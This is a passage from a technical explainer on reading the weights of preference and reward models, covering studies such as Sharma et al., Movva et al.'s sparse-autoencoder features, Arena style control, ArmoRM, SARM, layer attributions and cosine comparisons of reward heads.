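Sharma and colleagues also pulled every weight towards zero with a prior, whose strength they chose using held-out data. For the best single estimate, this prior works like a lasso penalty of 100 times the weight's absolute value. The penalty lowers a weight of 0.24 to about 0.20 if the feature differs in 10,000 pairs, but to about 0.04 if it differs in only 2,000. A feature can therefore look weak in such a model mainly because it differs in few pairs.

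A positive weight on agreement isn't enough to show that people like flattery. Users are often right, so accuracy can confound the effect of agreement, as it did with headings. Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness but used GPT-4 to judge it, and errors in those judgements could leave some of the effect of truthfulness in the weight on agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) returns to this question with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Across HH-RLHF and two other datasets, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues got more direct evidence from a separate test that compared convincing responses that confirmed a user's mistake with responses that corrected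 it. People tended to prefer the truthful responses, but not reliably.

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) builds a reward model from hand-chosen features. A language model rated each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and a logistic regression combined the ratings with the response's length. When this model picked the best of 16 responses to HH-RLHF prompts, another language model preferred its pick to a random response 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a standard reward model built on the same base model. On a second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

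Go and colleagues describe each weight as the importance of its feature for predicting choices. This interpretation needs care because their features include both "readability" and "easy to understand", which probably overlap heavily. They also include "helpfulness", which is close to what the annotators were judging and probably mediates the effect of features such as detail.

They also trained two copies of the model on separate sets of 10,000 pairs and found that the copies' scores agreed more closely than those of two standard reward models. This is good evidence that the predictions are stable, but scores can agree while weights change sign, as the refits with words and tokens showed. Comparing the weights from two different language models as raters was a more relevant check. The weights varied in size, but their order was generally consistent except for a few features.

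### Style in the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model that fits one number to each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to this model: the length of a response and its numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature, the model divides the difference between the two responses' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.02 before normalising, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33.

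| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Without length | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

In the full model, one more normalised unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28. Lists appear to matter more than three times as much in the second row as in the first. Responses with lists are presumably longer, so when the model leaves out length, the weight on lists includes some of length's effect.

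Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The new ranking may not reflect substance alone. Since every chatbot has its own score, the weight on length comes from matches between the same two chatbots in which the lengths vary, and a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make a response both longer and more accurate. The weight on length would then include some of the value of accuracy, and the adjustment would lower the scores of chatbots that write long answers by too much.

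LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, has since extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Length still has by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The next largest in magnitude is −0.043, for negative sentiment. If each response falls into exactly one sentiment level, only the differences between the levels' weights are meaningful, as with the classes of customer messages. The negative weight on neutral sentiment then doesn't by itself show that people dislike a neutral tone.

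Arena, as the site now calls itself, acknowledges that the analysis is still observational and that responses with a positive tone may also be better. It planned to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category. Competitors make similar adjustments. Scale AI's ranking controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Loading time can affect a user's vote even though it isn't part of the response.

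### Letting an algorithm find the features

A list written in advance can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore had a sparse autoencoder find the features. They applied their method separately to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on maths and coding:

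1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
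3. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses.
4. Have another language model apply the description to 300 new pairs, and keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
5. Fit one logistic regression per feature, with the difference in word count as the only control.

The regressions in the last step scale every feature to a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's weight is β, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of being chosen by exp(β). (The paper mistakenly has "log-odds" here.) For example, the feature for writing in prose instead of lists has a weight of −0.37 in one dataset, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 0.69.

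Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is the first response's win rate when it has more of the feature minus its win rate when the second response has more. They shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of −34 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time and the other response 67%. Sharma and colleagues measured from 50% instead, so their 6 points would be about 12 on this scale.

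To see how much of people's choices the features capture, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model that they fine-tuned on the same data. The numbers are AUCs, for which 0.5 is guessing:

| Dataset | 32 features | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 |
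| Mean | 0.672 | 0.766 |

The features capture nearly everything the reward model can predict about Arena votes but less than a third of what it can predict in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF weights therefore leave most of the predictable part of people's choices undescribed. Named features may still be able to describe it, since Sharma and colleagues' 23 features roughly matched a large preference model on part of the same dataset. The samples and measures differ, but GPT-4 may also have detected properties that the embeddings don't capture.

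Algorithms can sometimes choose features at least as well as people do. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) selects the features that best help a language model reconstruct the text, without using data on people's choices. It reports that the resulting preference models match or outperform ones based on Go and colleagues' features.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against people's own explanations. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people choose among four responses, some annotators explained their choice in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This shows that the features match things people say they noticed. However, the model was told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a list would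 match a feature for prose without lists. The test therefore supports the choice of features but not the signs of their weights.

### Relabelling votes against refusals

The strongest effect in the Arena data was against refusals, with a change in win rate of −31 points. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one response typically declined a toxic request while the other complied, and people almost always chose the one that complied.

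They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data. On the safety questions of a standard benchmark, where guessing would get 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% and the one trained with 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%. The difference between their scores on other skills, such as maths and following instructions, was within the margin of error.

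Movva and colleagues changed only the labels, so the result is good evidence that training on these votes caused the reward model's poor safety score. They state that they can't be sure the features affect people's preferences, and that they describe only what correlates with the voters' choices. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes those choices.

### Do people dislike sustainability?

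In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in a response's win rate. This may not mean that the annotators were hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Movva and colleagues found a likelier explanation in the pairs. Some responses brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping for environmental reasons. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting services that run on renewable energy. Such responses appeared because the dataset's developers had prompted one language model to write four responses with diverse values.

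The weight predicts choices in this dataset correctly. Suppose sustainability is off topic for 90% of prompts, where responses that mention it win 30% of the time, and on topic for the other 10%, where they win 60%. Overall they win 33% of the time, which is exactly a change of −34 points. A reward model that learned only this number would penalise sustainability even in answers to someone who asked how to cut household waste. Movva and colleagues warn developers about this kind of generalisation.

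Irrelevance may not fully explain the result. In a separate analysis, the weight on sustainability differed significantly with the annotators' politics and country. Everyone saw the same kinds of off-topic responses, so attitudes to the environment may have affected how much people minded them. Labeling each prompt by whether sustainability is relevant, then fitting separate weights for the relevant and irrelevant prompts, would show how much of the result relevance explains. Showing people the same response with and without the mention of sustainability would be a stronger test.

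### What else the size of a weight depends on

The preferences a dataset can reveal depend on how its developers produced the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, which often differed in whether they would discuss a topic such as abortion. Its features are therefore mostly about tone and refusal, while those of Community Alignment are about content, such as practical steps or social justice. People may still care about a feature that is missing from one of these lists.

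The same feature can have weights of opposite sign in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A developer who pooled the three datasets might find a weight near zero and conclude that jokes don't matter.

Rankings of features also depend on the scale. In the Arena data, refusals have a change of −31 points and differ in 16% of pairs, while Markdown formatting has a change of +19 points and differs in 45%. Refusals clearly matter more in a pair where they occur. But a feature that is zero in most pairs has a small standard deviation, so each active value counts as several standard deviations. If all of a feature's active values were the same size, the weights per standard deviation would be equally large, at about −0.26 for refusals and +0.26 for formatting.

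Movva and colleagues' main results come from a separate regression for each feature, so each weight also reflects anything that tends to occur with its feature, except length. They also ran joint regressions to compare their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. They took ten features from each of five datasets and fitted each dataset's ten together, and 43 of their 50 features had significant weights. When they added ten features from Inverse Constitutional AI, that number fell to 34.

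To find out whether people dislike refusals or only like explicit content, researchers need to include both features in one model. When Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals in this way, people's preference for explicit content persisted.

A feature's description can also be wrong. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass the significance test with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions fit well, and three outside researchers rated 47 features and found them all easy to interpret. But a description can be easy to interpret and still be inaccurate, and Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point for looking at the data.

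Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, test what a feature measures separately from what it is called. They generated 200 job application letters with known qualities, such as the applicant's years of experience and the prestige of the school. A discovered feature tracks a quality if the feature's scores correlate with that quality, and is about the quality if its name also matches. For example, a feature named "polished writing" could track school prestige. Its weight would then predict hiring decisions well but describe them wrongly. Real preference data don't come with known qualities to check features against.

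Random errors in the scores have a milder effect. They shrink the weight. Suppose that responses with more humour win 70% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.85, but the language model labelling the pairs gets 20% of them wrong. The responses labelled as more humorous then win only 62% of the time, and the weight falls to 0.49. A feature that is easy to recognise, such as a list, can therefore appear to matter more than humour even if people care about both equally.

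### When people disagree

Suppose that 60% of people have a weight of +1 on headings and 40% have a weight of −1. When two responses differ only in headings, the first group chooses the one with headings 73% of the time and the second group 27% of the time. Overall it wins

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 54.6%

of the time, so a model fitted to everyone's choices gives headings a weight of 0.19. This looks like a mild liking that most people share, but nobody in the population has a weight anywhere near 0.19. More data would only narrow the interval around it. If the groups were the same size, the weight would be zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about headings.

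To detect such disagreement, we need to know who made each choice. Community Alignment records this, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each weight varies between annotators, assuming that the annotators' weights on a feature are normally distributed. Annotators differed most on prose instead of lists, where the weights had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Although the mean is clearly negative, they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

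They then let this one weight differ between annotators and kept the others the same for everyone. With 16 conversations from each person, the AUC on that person's other choices rose by 1.1 points. The gain is small, but a developer can make this change without also tailoring the chatbot's political views to each user.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a model ignores such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, including who is choosing. They show that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so people with strong preferences have less influence than they would if the model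 averaged how much everyone valued each response.

One of their examples concerns information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Suppose 20% of students would value this information at +10, while the rest would find it slightly distracting and value it at −1. The average value is +1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But the response that includes it wins only 42% of comparisons, which gives a fitted weight of −0.34. This weight can't be read as the average student's benefit, because it is negative and the average benefit is positive.

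*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out that the Borda count may not choose an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose three people rank responses in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But B wins seven comparisons overall and A wins six, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The same thing happened in Xing's example because of uneven attention, but here everyone pays full attention and is completely consistent.

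### Letting people correct the weights

Another way to find out whether a weight describes what someone prefers is to ask them. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, a model could attribute the choice to Brown's small classes or to its coming first in the alphabet. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use this example in *From Weights to Words* to argue that choices alone often leave too many explanations open, and that people can help rule some out.

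A language model suggested reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films, each linked to a direction in a text embedding. About 900 people then made 20 choices each, either between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. Two of the three groups saw three inferred preferences after every choice. One of these groups could confirm or remove each preference, and the other could change each preference's rating on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The final fit pulled each person's weights towards these answers, much as a ridge penalty pulls weights towards zero.

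Restricting the model to the ten named dimensions already helped. Compared with ten random directions, it raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. These are the further effects of people's corrections:

| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change in accuracy, change the rating | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |
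| Preference for the corrected profile, confirm or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Preference for the corrected profile, change the rating | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The last two rows show how people compared a written profile based on the corrected weights with one based on the uncorrected weights. Positive numbers favour the corrected profile. All the effects in the table are statistically significant except the −0.7. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the changes in accuracy after the experiment, using a weaker pull towards people's answers than they had used to produce the profiles. The gains were smaller with the stronger pull. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the choices themselves contained little information.

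Letting people confirm or remove film preferences did not improve the predictions, but people clearly preferred the corrected profiles. Those profiles partly repeated what each person had just confirmed, so their approval is weak evidence that the weights explain their choices. People's choices don't show which profile is right either. If someone removes "loves action" but keeps choosing action films, the corrected model becomes less accurate, but the corrected profile may still describe the films they would like a service to recommend.

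## Reading the final-layer weights of neural reward models and classifiers

People could correct a profile of their film preferences because every weight belonged to a named dimension, which isn't true of the weights in a neural reward model's head. The head computes r = w·h + b, so its contributions add up as exactly as those of the small reward model. Someone comparing two responses might correctly report that the 512th coordinate of h accounts for 0.03 of a 0.8 difference in reward, but this explains nothing until we know what makes that coordinate rise. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model, has 4,096 such coordinates. They may not even be the right things to name, since rotating h and w together can leave every reward unchanged.

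Some researchers have rebuilt the reward model so that its last step adds up named quantities. Others leave the model unchanged and look for directions in h that they can name.

### Adding up rated qualities

ArmoRM, the reward model that Reber and colleagues tested by lengthening and shortening answers, adds up predicted ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it as follows:

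1. Take a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fix all its parameters.
2. Fit a linear regression from h to 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using eight datasets that contain them.
3. Train a small "gating" network on preference pairs. It reads the prompt and outputs one weight per rating. The weights can't be negative and always add up to one.

ArmoRM's reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. Suppose response A gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while B gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the weights on a maths prompt are 0.9 and 0.1, A wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the weights on a question about weapons are 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 0.78 to 0.52 with the same ratings. ArmoRM therefore has no single weight on safety.

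Both responses to a prompt get the same weights, so the difference between their scores is still exactly the sum of the weighted differences in their ratings. Comparing weights between prompts is riskier because the weights add up to one. A higher weight on safety forces other weights down, even if helpfulness matters as much as before.

The gating weights also leave something out. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so any sum with non-negative weights would favour long answers. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, chosen so that the result had no rank correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. Suppose the multiples are 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the gating weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Each extra point of predicted verbosity then lowers the reward by

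0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

although every gating weight is positive or zero. Like controlling for length on the Arena leaderboard, the correction could also remove some of the credit for what makes longer answers better.

Each of the 19 names needs separate evidence. Each predicted rating is a weighted sum of the same unnamed coordinates, and naming one of these sums "correctness" implies that it predicts correctness ratings for new responses. Even an accurate prediction could rely on something that usually accompanies correctness, such as a confident tone. On RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model based on Llama-3 8B. This is good evidence for the combined score, but it doesn't test whether any of the names is accurate.

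### A linear head on sparse-autoencoder features

Collecting 19 ratings is expensive. Sparse autoencoders find features without ratings, and people or language models can name the features later. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early attempt to do this with an existing reward model of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on six of its layers, then removed features and recorded how the reward changed. Removing one that was active on "I don't know" raised the reward of a response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for telling users they were right.

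A reader then checked the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940, which explains the penalty on web addresses. However, removing features, even several at once, usually closed only part of the gap in reward between two responses. The autoencoders for later layers also fitted worse, and their features were harder to interpret. An autoencoder trained on a finished reward model doesn't reproduce the hidden state perfectly, so its features never account for the whole reward.

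Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed this gap by building the features into the model, which they call SARM. Its reward is

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is how active feature i is at the last token of the response and wᵢ is its learned weight. They train it in two stages and name the features afterwards:

1. **Autoencoder.** Take a Llama-3 model and train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from its middle layer, using about a billion tokens of web text. With 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
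2. **Reward model.** Discard the layers above the middle one and attach the autoencoder's encoder, the half that computes the features, followed by a linear head. Keep the encoder fixed, and train the head and all the layers below the encoder on 80,000 preference pairs.
3. **Names.** Run the finished model on new responses, collect the passages that activate each feature, and ask GPT-4o to describe what they have in common.

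The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model, so a reward model can have readable features without losing accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues present features such as "calculations and programming", with a weight of +0.00080, and "derogatory and offensive", with a weight of −0.00083. The names describe the features' examples only loosely. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". One of the three examples for "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer further questions.

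### What editing one weight can test

To show that people can adjust SARM's preferences, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with chosen responses to safety prompts. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose clearly for the chosen responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses.

Much of this result follows from the formula. Multiplying wᵢ by c changes each reward by (c − 1) × wᵢ × zᵢ. If the weight is 0.0007 and c is 10, a response with an activation of 50 gains 0.315, and a response with an activation of zero gains nothing. Increasing a positive weight therefore had to raise the reward wherever the feature was active. The experiment adds that the feature was active mostly in good answers to safety prompts.

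A feature for polite refusals might pass this test as easily as one for safety. The comparison group also mixed rejected answers to safety prompts with all answers to other prompts, so an increase limited to the rejected safety answers would have been hard to see. Reporting those answers separately would show whether the feature distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones or only responds to the topic.

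### Can a feature change its meaning?

A feature's meaning can change even when the encoder is held fixed, because the encoder computes features from a hidden state, and the second stage of training changes the layers that produce that state. Suppose a feature responds to the hidden state's first coordinate, which is high for apologies in the original Llama model. If annotators often chose refusals, training could improve the fit by raising that coordinate for every refusal, with or without an apology. The feature would then indicate refusals, even though the encoder's weights hadn't changed.

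Zhang and colleagues name the features after the second stage, so the names at least describe the finished model. The claim that each feature stands for a single concept is more doubtful. The first stage gives a reason to expect it, because the autoencoder had to rebuild each hidden state from a few features. The second stage drops that requirement and trains the model only to predict preferences.

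Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of feature meanings before and after reward training. A developer could make one with little compute by passing the same texts through both versions of the lower layers and measuring how much the passages that activate each feature overlap. Zhang and colleagues did replace the pretrained encoder with a random one, which lowered the benchmark score from 73.6 to 68.4. This shows that pretraining helps prediction, but a feature can be useful for prediction even if its meaning changed during reward training.

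*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged, which rules out this kind of drift. It ranks features by how much more often they are active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and keeps the top 128 and the bottom 128. It then measures how far each hidden state points in each feature's direction. But a small non-linear network turns these 256 numbers into a score, so there is no longer one weight per feature and the score doesn't divide into separate contributions. The measurements also differ from the activations used to choose the features. A hidden state can point partly in a feature's direction even when the autoencoder treats the feature as inactive, so a name based on active cases may not describe the number the network receives.

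### Splitting the reward over the layers

We can also divide a reward by where in the network it comes from. The Skywork model has 32 layers, each with two components: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes the result. Every component adds its output to a running total, which starts with an embedding of the token and ends as h. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint from April, presents software that multiplies each of these outputs by the head's weights:

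r = w·embedding + Σ over layers of (w·attention + w·MLP) + b

The model rescales the final total before passing it to the head. For a given response, we can treat that rescaling as part of w, which makes the split exact.

By this measure, the reward comes mainly from the end of the network. In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, for safety and for correctness.

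Nadaf then compared the contributions with activation patching. This method runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response, recomputes the later layers, and records the change in reward. In one Skywork pair, the largest contributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, all from the last three MLPs. The largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53 for the first two MLPs and 6.09 for the first attention component.

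These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the swapping effects, across all 64 components:

| Source of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf tracked how the reward builds up from layer to layer in about 695 pairs per model, but each correlation in this table comes from a single pair, and each mean averages only three correlations. Swapping all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, so doing it for 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks per model.

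### Why contributions and swaps can disagree

Exact contributions can coexist with a negative correlation, for example in a network with three components. The early component outputs 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, and adds 0.1 times its output to the reward. The middle component adds 3 times the early component's output. The late component adds whatever brings its and the middle component's combined contribution to 5 times the early component's output, which is normally 2 for the preferred response. The preferred response therefore gets a reward of 5.1 and the rejected response gets 0.

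| Component | Contribution | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 0 |
| Late | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The early component contributes almost nothing directly, but the others depend on it, so swapping it removes the whole reward. Swapping the middle component changes nothing because the late one compensates. The contributions correctly add up to 5.1, but they rank the components in the opposite order from the effects of the swaps.

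Nadaf gives the same two reasons, that later layers depend on early ones and can compensate for each other. But compensation can't explain all the results. The late component in the example has an effect equal to its contribution because nothing comes after it. In a real model, only the final rescaling comes after the last MLP, so swapping that MLP's output should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Yet Nadaf reports near-zero effects for the late MLPs that make the largest contributions. Perhaps the analysis compared a contribution to one response with a difference between two, or the swaps missed the final token because the responses had different lengths. The size of the mismatch between contributions and effects therefore remains uncertain.

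ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so by default the software replaces the real head with the average of the model's 19 rating directions. The correlations for ArmoRM therefore probably apply to a score that the model never outputs.

However, the argument from the three-component network does not depend on data. Finding out what would happen if a component behaved differently requires changing that component and running the model.

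### Two heads at right angles that rank responses alike

Comparing whole heads by the cosine between their weight vectors can be badly misleading, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. This cosine is the usual way to compare heads when the coordinates of h can't be read one at a time. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

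They kept the Skywork model fixed and fitted new heads to its hidden states, using choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. Each person's head was the sum of a shared direction and a personal deviation, both built from a small set of learned columns. Because the individual columns are arbitrary, Eldagla and colleagues interpreted only the shared direction and each person's total. They then compared the shared direction with Skywork's original head:

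| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the original head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between the two sets of scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| The same correlation after removing the overlap | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of the original head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of the shared direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy after removing the overlap | 62.9% | 66.3% |

The scores from the two PRISM heads agree fairly well, even though the heads look unrelated when their cosine is compared with the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about ±0.016. Comparing weights by cosine treats all coordinates as independent and equally variable, but the coordinates of real hidden states are correlated and some vary more than others. For example, a model that scores responses only by word count has a cosine of 0 with one that scores them only by token count, but if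 the two counts have a correlation of 0.99, so do the scores.

Correlated coordinates seem to explain most of the agreement on PRISM, because the correlation falls only from 0.63 to 0.55 when the two directions are exactly at right angles. In Community Alignment, the small overlap between the directions explains nearly all of the agreement. A cosine of 0.055 can produce a correlation of 0.75 if responses differ about 20 times as much along the original head as along the rest of the new direction. The overlap then accounts for 56% of the variation in the new scores.

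Eldagla and colleagues state that removing the overlap leaves accuracy unchanged, which is roughly true for PRISM. In Community Alignment, removing it lowers accuracy by 4 of the 7 points that the shared direction had gained over the original head.

They also divided the Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. On the second half's held-out choices, the first half's direction was nearly as accurate as the second half's own (67.0% against 67.2%). Since directions fitted to two halves of the same dataset can differ this much, a low cosine between two reward heads is poor evidence that they reward different things. Comparing the heads' scores on the same responses is a better test.

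### Naming a direction with example texts

Researchers often compare a reward head with concept directions to find out what it rewards. They ask a language model for pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as confidence, and average the hidden states of the confident and unconfident responses separately. The difference between the averages is the concept direction. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the reward head is supposed to show that the head rewards confidence.

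Nadaf applied this method to the Skywork head, as did Eldagla and colleagues. Nadaf obtained a cosine of +0.26 for confidence and +0.25 for hedging, although the two concepts are close to opposites. Both sets of examples probably differed in something else that the head rewards. Nadaf also reports +0.34 for "agreement", while Eldagla and colleagues report −0.40 for "sycophancy". Agreement and sycophancy aren't identical, but someone who read only one of these papers could get the wrong idea of how the model treats flattery.

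As a causal check, Nadaf added each concept direction to the hidden state and measured the change in reward. The reward rose linearly for all six concepts tested on Skywork. But the slope was always between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as the formula r = w·h predicts for a change made close to the head. The check therefore adds little to the cosines, and it can't show whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

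Eldagla and colleagues measured how much the examples matter. They gave identical instructions to two language models and compared the resulting directions in Skywork's hidden states:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Directions from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99 with each other, so too few examples can't be the main reason the two models' directions differ. For repetition, the two models' directions point in roughly opposite ways, although the examples from both models looked correct.

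These differences are large compared with the alignments that researchers want to interpret. The shared direction's cosines with the 11 concepts were only 0.02 to 0.08 in absolute value. If two fluency directions have a cosine of 0.78 with each other, a third direction's cosines with them can differ by up to 0.67. That is more than ten times the cosine of 0.06 that Eldagla and colleagues found for fluency. When they repeated the analysis with the second model's examples, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity no longer stood out from random directions.

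The concepts also overlap. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so a head's alignment with both should count as one finding. By one measure, the 11 concepts amounted to about 3.5 independent directions. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models.

### Personal weights and a formatting error

The personal deviations did not measurably improve accuracy. When Eldagla and colleagues set them all to zero, accuracy on Community Alignment fell by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't help, and neither did testing only people with at least 200 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting a deviation to five choices lowered accuracy by about 1 point compared with using the shared direction alone.

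A method that can't detect personal differences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with known differences. In a simulated population, each person's own direction predicted 91% of choices on one split, compared with 52% for a single direction fitted to everyone. They also added opposite preferences for two groups of users to the hidden states from PRISM, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The added preferences were strong, so weaker ones could have gone undetected.

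This seems to conflict with Movva and colleagues, who improved predictions on the same dataset by letting people differ in how much they liked prose instead of lists. But the gain was only 1.1 points of AUC, and the two studies used different samples and measures. Movva and colleagues also had an easier problem, because they had already found the feature on which annotators differed most and had to estimate only one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues' main model had to find useful directions among 4,096 dimensions and estimate eight numbers per person. With a single column, their model could only scale or reverse the whole score for each person, and couldn't make lists matter more relative to anything else. Adding the prose-versus-lists feature to Eldagla and colleagues' model would show whether the hidden states lack the information or the fitting fails to find it.

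Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, an earlier way of personalising reward models that requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They first had to correct LoRe's published code. It stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. LoRe could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the original Skywork head.

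Testing on held-out data did not reveal the error, because the held-out pairs contained it too. The best sign of a problem was the high score. In Sun and colleagues' examples, annotators are between 67% and 84% reliable, so a model that agrees with 98% of their choices has probably learned something other than their preferences. The error also affected the weights. Every learned column converged on the direction that detected the brackets, so it would have been wrong to interpret the columns as different tastes.

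A second error was harder to notice. The code was supposed to keep the columns close to the original reward head, but it loaded the model without that head and took a column from an internal layer instead. Before interpreting a head, it is worth checking that w·h + b reproduces the model's own reward for a few responses.

### Linear probes and the direction that steers

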